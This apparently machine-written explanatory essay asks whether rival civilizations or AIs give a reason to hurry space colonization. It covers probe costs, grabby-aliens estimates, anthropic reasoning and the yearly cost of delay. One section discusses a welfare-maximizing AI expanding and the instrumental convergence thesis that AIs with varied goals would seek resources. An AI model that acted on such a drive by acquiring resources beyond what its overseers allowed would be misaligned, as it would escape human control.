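# Competition for cosmic resources: do rival civilizations or AIs give a reason to expand into space quickly?

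## What is the race for space, and why would a rival make anyone hurry?

Civilizations compete for cosmic resources when they expand into space and their probes can reach the same stars. The subject is almost entirely theoretical because nobody has detected another civilization or sent a spacecraft to another star, so the literature consists of cosmology, engineering estimates, game theory and ethics. The practical question is whether a possible rival gives a civilization, or an AI, a reason to expand sooner than it otherwise would.

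Suppose there are two civilizations, A and B, with one unclaimed galaxy between them, ten million light years from each. Both can send spacecraft at close to the speed of light. If B did not exist, A would lose very little by waiting a thousand years, because the galaxy would still have nearly all its stars and A could use it for billions of years afterwards. But suppose B does exist, and its spacecraft will arrive five hundred years after A's would if A left now. If A waits a thousand years, B will get there first and A will lose the whole galaxy, permanently if B can hold what it settles.

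S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord treat the general case in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021). In their model each expanding civilization fills a growing sphere of galaxies, and only two things stop it: contact with another such sphere, or the accelerating expansion of space, which eventually carries the remaining galaxies out of reach. A civilization with no neighbours therefore ends up with nearly the same territory whether it starts this millennium or the next. One with neighbours ends up with what it reached before they did. (Robin Hanson and colleagues' grabby aliens model is one attempt to estimate when such meetings would happen.)

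The rivals could be countries or companies on Earth rather than aliens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a similar race between them in a period when AI makes technology advance very fast. Whoever settled other star systems first might keep them indefinitely.

### What there is to take, and what it costs to reach

The territory is vast but finite. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, nothing sent from here could ever reach some of the galaxies visible today. The reachable universe is the matter that a probe leaving now could eventually reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its limit at 16.5 billion light years for something moving at the speed of light, a distance that takes in about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks in proportion to the probe's speed and the volume with the cube of that speed, so a probe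 at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter.

That calculation assumes that the craft maintains its speed, but the expansion of space slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86 per cent further if it stops every billion years to accelerate again.

A civilization would send self-replicating probes over such distances rather than a colonizing fleet. These spacecraft build copies of themselves, and anything else they have plans for, from material at the destination. One probe lands on an asteroid and builds solar collectors and then a factory, which launches probes to the other stars of that galaxy. Claiming a galaxy therefore takes about as many resources as landing one small machine in it.

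Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how much that is in *Eternity in six hours*. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and to automate any task they can perform. Their standard replicator, the part that has to arrive in working order, weighs 30 grams. They based this figure partly on biology, since an acorn weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building an acorn factory. Their upper bound is a 500-ton design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

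Most of the launch mass goes on braking. A fixed launcher, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, supplies the initial speed, so the probe carries fuel only to stop. The relativistic rocket equation gives the amount:

$$\Delta v = c \tanh\left(\frac{I_{sp}}{c}\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the speed to shed, $m_0$ the mass at launch, $m_1$ the mass that finally lands, and $I_{sp}$ the effective speed of the exhaust. The mass ratio grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. A fission rocket needs about a million times the replicator's mass to stop it from half the speed of light, whereas an antimatter rocket can stop it from 99 per cent of the speed of light with about a hundred times. Armstrong and Sandberg round the masses up and cost four designs:

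| Braking | Launch mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in reach | Total launch energy | Time for the Sun to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 1.1 × 10²⁹ J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.4 × 10³⁰ J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 5.3 × 10²⁹ J | 2.3 hours |
| None (the expansion of space slows the probe) | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁸ J | 24 minutes |

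These times are based on a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors in orbit that capture much of a star's output. The swarm runs at one-third efficiency and powers a launcher that loses half the energy it receives. It would use less than 0.1 per cent of the mass of the Solar System's planets, and Armstrong and Sandberg think it could be built in decades. With the 500-ton replicator, the launch takes between 754 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output, which is still short on a cosmic scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate under a minute of the Sun's output, but this is a minimum because it assumes one 1 kg probe for each of 10 billion galaxies, with no spares and no losses.

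At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a collision with a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 to each galaxy in the hope that one gets through. At the lower speeds, two are enough. They regard their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest part of the design. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. For the most distant targets, their formula gives about 31 probes per galaxy, and ten times as much dust would raise that to some 700 trillion. They concede that in such a universe it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to the Milky Way.

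If the estimate is anywhere near right, though, one solar system has enough energy to start the settlement of everything in reach, and the remaining question is when a civilization starts. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that older civilizations have a large first-mover advantage, a lasting gain that comes from starting earlier and not from being stronger or more efficient. This advantage is greater between civilizations that have reached technological maturity, the state of having nearly every capability that physics allows, because the latecomer cannot count on catching up by inventing a better engine.

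### Who would want it

A welfare-maximizing AI, which aims for the greatest total well-being regardless of who enjoys it, might expand into space. It would seek matter and energy to support lives that go well, and twice as many galaxies can support roughly twice as many lives.

Most other large goals also give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The superintelligent will* that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, a claim he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Resources are the plainest example, since an AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to build monuments could both use energy.

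In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis on agents with randomly chosen desires, and could support it only in part. He found that such agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their present desires, but he does not think they are more likely than not to seek resources. This seems a fair objection to the claim that almost any AI would expand. It matters less for the race, because only agents that can always use more material for their goals would compete for distant galaxies.

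Even a civilization whose goal has no natural ceiling may not want the whole reachable universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that cosmic expansion will eventually separate every gravitationally bound group of galaxies from the others. A civilization that cares only about the parts of itself that stay in contact therefore gains little once it has the largest bound cluster it can get. A civilization that values total well-being has no such limit, because a good life counts in full even in a galaxy that will never exchange another signal with this one. Impatience does not set a limit either, because an agent that discounts the future steeply places almost no present value on either a galaxy it will acquire in a billion years or the resources it will spend launching a probe in a hundred million years.

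Fear could also drive a civilization to expand, even if it doesn't want more resources. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilizations that would each be content to leave the universe empty, but that each fear another might take galaxies and use them against it. Each can work out that the others have the same fear, and that its own defensive expansion will look like an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that grabbing the universe first always minimizes the risk and takes very few resources. This conclusion is too hasty, because although launching early may take little energy, it also requires a civilization to decide early what its probes will do when they arrive, and to give up whatever it would have learned by waiting.

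### What delay costs when nobody else is there

Without rivals there is almost no hurry. The edge of the reachable universe draws in by about one light year per year, so the fraction of its volume lost each year is roughly $3/(16.5\times10^{9})$, which Ord gives as one part in 5 billion. In absolute terms that is three galaxies a year. In relative terms a million years of delay loses 0.02 per cent, and it takes 50 million years to lose 1 per cent. Ord infers that a year's wait is worthwhile if it improves the speed of the probes, the chance of success or the quality of what the civilization does in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. (These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. If the acceleration ceased, there might be no finite limit at all.)

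### Launching, arriving and using

"Haste" can mean launching early, arriving early or using resources early, and a civilization can do any one of these without the others.

A ship that launches later can arrive first if it is slightly faster. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, at near light speed, increasing speed by about one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. A civilization whose engines are still improving may therefore do best to wait for a while, because its later ships could overtake any it launched now.

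A civilization that hurries to reach a galaxy need not use its resources right away. Ord describes a physical reason to wait. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the background radiation will be a trillion times colder than it is now, so the same store of energy might allow a trillion times as much computation. Sandberg puts the possible loss from using resources too early at a factor of 10³⁰. Both numbers are best read as upper bounds. Ord doubts that hardware could work reliably at such temperatures, and he notes that Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel have questioned the strategy.

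A rival gives A a direct reason only to arrive early, because B takes the galaxy from A by getting there first. A's launch date matters only because it affects when A arrives, and how fast A consumes the galaxy has no effect on who got there first. Competition can still push A to launch or consume resources early if that helps it win, for instance if A burns nearby matter to power faster probes. But any loss from using resources early must then be subtracted from what A wins.

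### What the argument for haste depends on

To get from "someone else may be expanding" to "hurry", four things have to be true.

1. **Rivals exist**, near enough in space and time to contest the same matter. Sandberg notes that if civilizations are sparse enough, the distance at which they would meet lies beyond the limit of the reachable universe, and nobody need worry about pre-emption.
2. **Delay costs territory.** A rival may be so far ahead, or so far behind, that a year either way transfers hardly any galaxies from one side to the other.
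3. **Claims last.** If a stronger latecomer can evict the first arrival, coming first buys only temporary possession. Sandberg simply assumes that nobody can profitably take a claimed resource. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that star systems are probably easier to hold than to seize, but they know of no canonical discussion of the question.
4. **The rival's use is worse.** For a civilization that wants the galaxies for itself this is trivially true. For a welfare-maximizing AI it is an open question, because well-being in B's galaxies counts exactly as much as well-being in A's. Territory that goes to an equally benevolent and equally capable rival is no loss.

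As a rough simplification, the conditions multiply. Let $p$ be the probability that a relevant rival exists, $s$ the share of reachable matter that passes to it for each year of delay, $h$ the probability that claims hold, and $r$ the value of a galaxy in the rival's hands as a fraction of its value in one's own. The expected yearly cost of delay due to competition is then

$$p \times s \times h \times (1 - r)$$

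on top of the one part in 5 billion that goes to cosmic expansion in any case. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. The last factor can also exceed one, since $r$ is negative if the rival would fill its galaxies with suffering. A large product is still not enough to justify a launch, because a year of waiting also buys something (better probes, fewer mistakes, a clearer idea of what the galaxies are for), and the cost of delay has to be larger than that.

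## Are there alien rivals, and when would their expansion meet ours?

We can estimate the distance to the nearest rival only from indirect evidence: the history of life on Earth, the date at which humans appeared, and a sky that looks empty. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) combines all three in the grabby aliens model. In this model, a grabby civilization expands steadily, visibly changes the space it holds, and stops only when it meets another one. Once it holds a region, no one can evolve there and find the space around them empty, as humans apparently do. Civilizations that stay at home or die out are called "quiet" and do not compete for space.

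The model has three parameters: a power that sets how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilizations rises over cosmic time, a constant that sets how many are born overall, and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and colleagues assume that all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed, partly because competition would push each one to expand as fast as it could.

### Hard steps

The power comes from hard steps, unlikely evolutionary transitions that must all occur before intelligent life appears. Brandon Carter introduced the statistical model in 1983. Suppose that a planet stays habitable for a time $T$, and that the $i$th step would take $a_i$ years on average, where $a_i$ is much longer than $T$. Each step then has only a small chance, roughly $T/a_i$, of happening in time. If $n$ of them have to happen one after another, the chance that all of them do is about

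$$P(T) \approx \frac{T^n}{n!\,a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}$$

The chance that intelligent life evolves on a planet grows as the $n$th power of the time available, where $n$ is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Harder steps make intelligent life rarer but don't change the exponent.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each would take far longer than a lifetime to appear in a given cell. But the body has some 30 trillion cells, and often one of them acquires all the mutations it needs.

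Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of steps from the timing of life on Earth. On the rare planets where all $n$ steps succeed within a habitable window of length $T$, each step takes about $T/(n+1)$ on average, regardless of its difficulty, and about the same amount of time remains at the end. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years long, with roughly 1.1 billion years left for complex life, which suggests four steps. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests twelve or thirteen. They choose a power of six as a cautious middle value and treat 3 to 12 as plausible. The evidence is thin because it consists of two intervals from one planet, and the resulting estimates differ by a factor of three.

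### Why humans look early, and how rivals would explain it

About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last two thousand times as long. If their planets stay habitable for as long as the stars shine, nearly all intelligent life should appear long after today, because under the power law with six hard steps, a planet that lasts ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing it. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 per cent of civilizations for almost any number of hard steps. Even if no planet lasts more than 10 billion years, humans are in roughly the earliest 11 per cent if there are six hard steps.

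Their explanation is that if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, any civilization that evolves in empty space has to do so before then. Life on long-lived planets would be too late, because another civilization will have taken those planets by the time the hard steps there are likely to be complete. Humans are early compared with everyone who might have evolved in a universe that stayed empty, but not compared with those who can evolve before it fills.

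Hanson and colleagues also estimate the overall birth rate of grabby civilizations by treating today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. Most would have begun earlier if they were much more common, and most would begin later if they were much rarer. The estimate assumes that humans have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, even if they never do, and that their time and place are no more special than those of the others.

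An alternative explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are bad places for life. Many keep one face permanently towards their star, suffer violent flares or lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that this explanation works only if it rules out nearly all small stars, and that it assumes intelligence can evolve only on planets much like Earth. Ocean worlds, for instance, would avoid most of these problems. This is a fair objection to confident claims that small stars are barren, but it doesn't show that they host intelligent life. If small stars don't host intelligent life, most of the puzzle disappears, along with the model's main reason for expecting rivals.

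### What the empty sky says about speed

Suppose a civilization a billion light years away starts expanding at 10 per cent of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light reaches Earth after a billion years and its probes after ten billion, so astronomers would have nine billion years to notice it. If it expanded at 90 per cent of the speed of light, they would have about 110 million years.

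If rivals were common and expanded slowly, we would expect to see some of them. Hanson and colleagues find that the regions these rivals had altered would usually look much larger than the full Moon. If rivals expand quickly, most of the places from which one could see them are already inside their territory, where observers like us would not have evolved. Since we see no rivals, Hanson and colleagues consider speeds below a third of the speed of light very unlikely and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

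After estimating all three parameters, they simulate the births of grabby civilizations and the growth of their spheres. They estimate that grabby civilizations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that an expansion starting from Earth would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. More hard steps mean earlier meetings. The middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from 0.49 to 2.2 billion years with a power of six and half the speed of light, and from 0.19 to 0.88 billion years with a power of twelve and three quarters of the speed of light.

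These times hold only if both sides are expanding. If a rival's expansion front would reach Earth in a billion years, and a human front sets out today at the same speed, the two will meet in about 500 million years.

The distance between neighbours follows from the number of galaxies each one ends up with. Hanson and colleagues use a density of about 70 million galaxies in a cube 3.26 billion light years on a side, so a territory of 100,000 to 30 million galaxies is between 0.4 and 2.5 billion light years across. (This and the later spacings use today's distances and ignore any further stretching of space.) Even the largest of these territories has only about a thousandth of the galaxies in the reachable universe. If the model is right, humanity would not get most of the galaxies Ord counted as within reach, even if it expanded quickly.

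All of these figures assume that our date is typical. If humans are among the first civilizations to appear, rivals would be further away and we would meet them later, but the simple power law also fits worst in that case. The short end of the range is therefore a more reliable guide than the long end to what the model implies, though not to what the universe is like.

### Olson's models of aggressive expansion

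Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that their model is a modest variation on the work of S. Jay Olson, a physicist who had been modelling "aggressively expanding civilizations" for several years. In Olson (2015), *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, the fraction of space still empty at time $t$ is

$$g(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right)$$

Here $f(t')$ is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of volume, and $V(t',t)$ is the volume that a civilization starting at time $t'$ has filled by time $t$. The integral is the average number of civilizations that started early enough and near enough to have reached a given place, and the exponential gives the chance that none has. Physicists use the same formula for bubbles that form and grow during a phase transition.

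Olson's model differs from the grabby aliens model mainly in the rate at which civilizations appear. Olson ties this rate to the formation of Earth-like planets, with a delay of 4.5 to 6 billion years for evolution, and gives no extra advantage to planets that last longer. Without any expanders, species like ours would then appear on average 14.9 to 17.1 billion years after the Big Bang, give or take about five billion. Humans are therefore only slightly early, and rivals aren't needed to explain our arrival date. Olson instead assumes that a civilization able to take over its own galaxy has around a one in ten chance or better of expanding to others. He then asks how common such civilizations could be, given when we arrived.

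The answer depends heavily on whether humans arrived at the average date or late. Olson's figures imply that expanding civilizations already hold about 3 to 10 per cent of space if we arrived at the average date, 36 to 51 per cent if we were one standard deviation late, and 82 to 93 per cent if we were two standard deviations late. Hanson and colleagues' estimate is in the middle range.

Yet Olson's civilizations are much further apart than those in the grabby aliens model. Adding up the births to date in his simplest model puts neighbouring origins about 10 billion light years apart if civilizations expand at half the speed of light and we appeared at the average time, or 4 billion if we are one standard deviation late. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the spacings are about 18 and 7.5 billion light years. The two models can still fill a similar share of space because the births are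 timed differently. In the grabby aliens model, a steep power law bunches births together in time, so the civilizations are young and need to be close together to have filled half the universe. Olson's have been appearing for some six billion years, so the oldest have had time to grow huge.

The empty sky is evidence against slow, conspicuous rivals, but much weaker evidence against fast ones. In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015), Olson calculates that where any expanding region is visible, the nearest would typically cover about 1 per cent of the sky (some two thousand full Moons), give or take a factor of ten. But in every scenario of his earlier estimates, fewer than one civilization would be visible on average if they expanded at 90 per cent of the speed of light. In *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*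 (Olson, 2018), he points out that we might see none beyond the Milky Way even if a substantial part of the universe is already full.

### If there were no hard steps

In 2025, Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps idea. They proposed that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans took so long to evolve because Earth's environment only gradually became suitable for each stage. The wait would then have been mostly a fixed delay rather than a run of unlikely events. Hanson and colleagues had already accepted that such delays would lower the power in their model. If the power is low enough, long-lived planets lose most of their advantage and humans no longer look early.

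Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, cites this challenge as one reason to build a simpler model. He assumes only that every galaxy has the same constant chance per year of producing a self-spreading front, that all fronts move at the same speed, and that none began before a chosen date. With that date set at 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of space would be full today if one galaxy in a million had ever launched a front at a tenth of the speed of light. For fronts close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. At the galaxy density Kipping uses, the galaxies that launched fronts would be about 1.5 billion light years apart in the slow case and 15 billion in the fast one.

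He probably overstates these distances somewhat, because he assumes a constant launch rate. That makes a launch nine billion years ago as likely as one today, and early launches fill the most space. Still, his result agrees with Olson's that fast rivals could fill half the universe from origins many billions of light years apart. Without the hard steps, then, the nearest rival is farther away, and our early date no longer gives us a reason to think rivals exist.

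Kipping's formula also shows that our existence sharply limits the density of rivals. A tenfold increase in the launch rate raises the filled share of space from half to 99.9 per cent but only about halves the distance between origins. Fast rivals therefore can't be much closer than this unless we live in a rare gap. The formula doesn't limit how far away they can be, since one launch per trillion galaxies would be just as compatible with an empty Milky Way.

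### The case that we are alone

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we may well be alone, or nearly alone, in the observable universe. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply a best guess for each factor, such as the chance that life starts on a suitable planet. This hides the uncertainty in some of the factors, which covers many orders of magnitude, and can give a large average number of civilizations even when the most likely number is zero.

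Olson and Ord consider how many human-level civilizations appear every billion years in a cube a billion light years on a side. Before taking account of our own existence, they would treat every order of magnitude between $10^{10}$ and $10^{-100}$ as equally plausible. Over more than four fifths of that range, the expected number in the whole reachable universe is below one. That fraction depends on where the range stops, and would be much lower if it stopped at $10^{-20}$, so it shouldn't be read as an 80 per cent chance that we are alone. Still, "the universe is so big that there must be someone" is a weak argument, because the universe's size can't make up for a chance that might be a hundred orders of magnitude smaller than we think.

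### What our own existence tells us

Whether to accept this conclusion depends on anthropic reasoning, which draws inferences from the fact that we exist. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson 2020) compares two approaches. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were drawn at random from the actual civilizations in some chosen class. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories that make someone in exactly our situation more likely to exist, which in practice means theories with many civilizations in our situation.

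The self-indication assumption makes being alone very improbable. A universe with a thousand times as many species like ours gets a thousand times the weight, up to the point where expanding civilizations leave no room for any more. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, $v$ their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and $s$ a constant that depends on the history of the universe. Starting from equal weight on every order of magnitude of $\alpha$, Olson arrives at the distribution

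$$P(\alpha) = s\,v^3 e^{-\alpha s v^3}$$

The share of space still empty is $e^{-\alpha s v^3}$, so under this distribution every share between zero and one is equally likely. On average, half of space is full. Hanson and colleagues get a similar result, but this calculation doesn't rely on hard steps or any puzzle about when we appeared. Kipping weights the rates differently and gets the highest score for a universe that is 63 per cent full.

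The self-sampling assumption gives much less support for rivals. Kipping points out that those who evolve in an empty region will find it empty whether the rest of the universe is deserted or 99.999 per cent full, so they learn almost nothing from that observation. We can learn a little more from the date at which we appeared. Olson's earlier estimates rely on that date, but they assume that expanding civilizations exist. Someone who starts with the wide uncertainty of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord and rejects the self-indication assumption can reasonably think that there is probably nobody to race, while someone who accepts the assumption should expect rivals. No astronomical observation so far settles which of them is right. The choice of assumption probably affects the estimated chance that a rival exists more than the number of hard steps does.

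The same assumption also affects how fast we should expect rivals to expand. Olson and Ord show that it means dividing the prior probability of each speed by the cube of that speed, because slow fronts leave more room for species like ours. If we initially thought that 10 per cent and 90 per cent of the speed of light were equally likely to be the practical limit, we would then favour the slower one by 729 to 1. Rivals would then be closer together but slower.

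Seeing no expanding civilizations is evidence for faster expansion. In Olson's calculation, the chance of seeing none is $v^3$, where $v$ is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. That chance is about one in a thousand at a tenth of the speed of light and 73 per cent at nine tenths. A perfect search that found nothing would exactly cancel the shift towards slow speeds, but astronomers are far from completing one. The largest survey Olson cites looked for waste heat from about 100,000 galaxies, all nearby on a cosmological scale.

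### Rivals that are hard to see

The arguments from the empty sky all assume that expansion is easy to see. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that it might not be. He thinks that once a civilization has industry in space that AI can run and repair, it can use few of its resources to send probes to other stars as insurance against disaster at home. A 10 kg probe at 1 per cent of the speed of light has about as much kinetic energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors near Earth would receive in nine hours, and at that speed probes could cross the Galaxy in ten million years. They could stay dormant for long periods, use little material and give off little waste heat.

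If even one old civilization within reach had sent such probes, Ivliev would expect some trace of them in or near the Solar System. Nobody has found any, so he infers that such civilizations probably never arose in the part of the Galaxy from which they could have reached us. This inference is weaker than it sounds, because hardly anyone has looked for small, inactive objects on the Moon or among the asteroids.

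Quiet expansion is also a weak explanation for the empty sky on its own. Ivliev rejects the idea that advanced civilizations all choose to stay home, because a single exception could seed a large region. The same objection applies to the idea that they all expand discreetly. If there are many expanding civilizations and a few want to use whole galaxies, we should see those few unless they expand very fast or are very far away.

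Hanson and colleagues accept that the estimate of speed would have no basis if every rival were hard to see. In their model, halving the speed halves the average distance between civilizations but doesn't change when they appear or meet. At a tenth of the speed of light, neighbours would be less than about half a billion light years apart, and a human expansion at the same speed would still meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. This holds only if quiet expanders stop new civilizations from evolving in their territory. If they leave room for newcomers, they set no deadline for new civilizations to evolve and can't explain why humans are early. We might also be inside their territory already without knowing it.

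### How far away a rival might be

The dense scenarios below need the most assumptions: several hard steps, habitable planets around long-lived stars, and humanity appearing at a typical date. The sparse scenario doesn't require hard steps, but it needs some reason to believe that expanders exist, such as the self-indication assumption. Being alone requires only that one of the poorly understood steps towards an expanding civilization be extremely improbable. The limit of 33 billion light years in that row is twice the radius of the reachable universe, because both sides would be expanding.

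| Scenario | Basis | Distance between neighbouring origins | Time until the fronts meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Expanding civilizations are extremely rare | More than 33 billion light years | Never |
| Sparse | Olson's birth rate, at 50 to 90% of light speed | 4 to 18 billion light years | About 5 to 16 billion years if both start now, sooner if the rival has a head start |
| Dense | Hanson and colleagues, with fast and visible rivals | 0.4 to 2.5 billion light years | 0.2 to 2 billion years |
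| Dense but hidden | The same model at 10% of light speed | Less than about 0.5 billion light years | 0.2 to 2 billion years |

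## What does a year's delay cost if alien rivals exist?

A civilization with no rivals loses about one part in 5 billion of its reachable matter for each year it waits. Toby Ord has suggested a rule of thumb for one that does have rivals. If civilizations expand at a fraction $f$ of the speed of light and arise about $D$ light years apart, one that delays for a year loses roughly

$$\frac{3f}{D}$$

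of the resources it would otherwise have got. Ord worked this out off the cuff and warned that he might have overlooked something. But the result is easy to derive, and it survives most of the obvious complications.

Suppose A and B are $D$ light years apart and both expand at a fraction $f$ of the speed of light. If they start on the same day, their fronts meet halfway, so A's territory has a radius of $D/2$. If A starts a year late, B covers $f$ light years in that year and the two fronts split the remaining gap equally, so A's radius is $(D-f)/2$. The delay moves the border by $f/2$ light years, at most half a light year, which is a fraction $f/D$ of A's radius. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so a small percentage loss of radius reduces the volume by about three times that percentage. If A has rivals at this distance on every side, it loses about $3f/D$ of its territory.

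Without the delay, the fronts would have met after $T = D/2f$ years. The loss from each year of delay is $1.5/T$, which depends on the fronts' speed only through $T$. If the fronts would meet in a billion years, each year of delay loses 1.5 parts in a billion, whether they travel at a tenth or nine tenths of the speed of light.

### How much the assumptions matter

The derivation assumes that space is static, that both sides expand at the same speed from about the same date, and that whichever side arrives first keeps what it takes.

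The derivation assumes static space, but it also holds in expanding space if we use measures of distance and time that Ord describes, which take out the expansion. Comoving distance uses the galaxies as a grid, so the distance between them stays roughly constant as they drift apart. Conformal time is scaled so that light always crosses the same comoving distance per conformal year. A front that keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes, as in Kipping's model, also covers a constant comoving distance per conformal year. The derivation therefore carries over unchanged, with $D$ as today's distance and one year now equal to one conformal year. The only difference is a time limit. Only 16.5 billion conformal years remain, even if ordinary time goes on forever, so two fronts never meet if they start more than $33f$ billion light years apart.

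If the speeds differ, A's loss depends on B's speed, not A's, because B takes the ground it covers while A waits. In B's direction, A loses three times B's speed divided by $D$. A rival expanding at a tenth of the speed of light gains only a tenth as much from our waiting as one expanding at light speed.

Real civilizations would also be scattered at random, which makes "the distance between civilizations" ambiguous. If there are $n$ of them per cubic light year, all starting at the same time, the yearly loss averaged over random positions is about $4.4f n^{1/3}$. If $D$ means the side of a cube that contains one civilization on average, the 3 in Ord's rule should be 4.4. If it means the average distance to the nearest neighbour, which is shorter, the 3 should be 2.4. Either way, the rule is accurate to within a factor of about 1.5.

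If claims aren't permanent, a year's delay costs less than the formula implies.

### Three distances

If rivals are a billion light years away and expansion fronts move at close to the speed of light, a year's delay reduces the resources we could claim by about one part in 300 million. That is about 16 times the loss without rivals, but still tiny. The difference becomes noticeable only with very long delays. The middle column below gives Ord's figures for an empty universe, extended to a thousand years, and the last column applies the same geometry as above.

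| Delay | Share lost without rivals | Share lost with rivals a billion light years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.0003% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 3% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 27% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | All of it |

In the bottom row the rival's front has reached the home planet.

The yearly loss would reach one part in a million, about 5,500 times the loss without rivals, only if rivals were about 3 million light years away. That is slightly farther than the Andromeda galaxy, and matter is not evenly spread on that scale. Cosmologists often treat it as evenly spread only above about 300 million light years. At shorter distances, moving the border by half a light year usually means giving up some empty space, and very occasionally a whole galaxy. One part in a million is the average of these outcomes.

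With a rival 1,000 light years away, the loss is 0.3 per cent a year, more than 16 million times the loss without rivals, so a decade's delay would matter. But both civilizations would be inside the Milky Way, and a fast-expanding neighbour that had started more than a thousand years before us would already have arrived. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence for two neighbours to start within the same thousand years.

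The estimates of spacing from the previous section give losses near the low end of these cases. If fronts meet in 200 million to 2 billion years, as in the dense scenario, the loss from a year's delay is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion. In the sparse scenario, with origins 4 to 18 billion light years apart, it is between one part in 2.7 billion and one part in 6.7 billion. The last figure is lower than the loss with no rivals because a year's delay moves the border with a rival by $f/2$ light years but pulls in the limit of an unopposed expansion by $f$.

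A civilization that waits loses time as well as territory. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord models a delay as a shift of humanity's whole future to a later date. If something outside our control fixes the end date, a year's delay loses about one year at the final level of value, minus one year at today's level. That loss is the same however long the future lasts, while the loss from missing territory grows with the length of the future because it makes every later year worse. If rivals are a billion light years away and the level of value is steady, the lost territory outweighs the lost year once a civilization expects to use its galaxies for more than about 330 million years.

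### If the rival has already started

A rival with a head start of $H$ years has already covered $fH$ light years, so only the remaining gap is in play, and the yearly loss becomes

$$\frac{3f}{D-fH}$$

If a rival arose a billion light years away and has been expanding at nearly the speed of light for 900 million years, the gap is down to 100 million light years. The loss from a year's delay is then up to one part in 33 million, ten times the loss with a simultaneous start. A head start of 999 million years raises that maximum to three parts in a million. (Strictly, the head start $H$ should be in conformal years, which makes an old head start count for somewhat more.) If the rival starts after us, the loss is smaller than with a simultaneous start, because our lead adds to the distance it has to make up.

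These percentages can mislead. Competition raises the share of galaxies a civilization loses by delaying, but it lowers the number lost because there are fewer to lose. A civilization with no rivals loses three galaxies for each year of delay. At the density implied by Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, one with simultaneous rivals a billion light years away ends up with about 560,000 galaxies and loses one for every 600 years or so of delay. If all its rivals have a 900-million-year head start, it ends up with about 560 galaxies and loses one for every 60,000 years of delay.

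A civilization that knew where its neighbours were should judge a delay by the share of its eventual galaxies it would lose, because any benefit of waiting would also apply only to those galaxies. One that doesn't know should also weigh each possibility by how many galaxies it would hold. Suppose it gives even odds to being alone and to having rivals a billion light years away. Nearly all of its expected galaxies come from the case where it is alone, so its expected loss from a year's delay is still about one part in 5 billion. For an agent that values galaxies in proportion to their number, the possibility of such rivals adds almost no reason to hurry. *What Is At Stake?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, similarly concludes that if there are aliens, not all of the universe's future value depends on what we do now.

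The same correction applies to the earlier formula for the expected loss from competition, where $s$ was a share of all reachable matter. This makes $s$ equal to $3f/D$ times the fraction of that matter the civilization would hold. For rivals a billion light years away, $s$ is about 8 parts in 100 trillion.

### Where the winnable galaxies are

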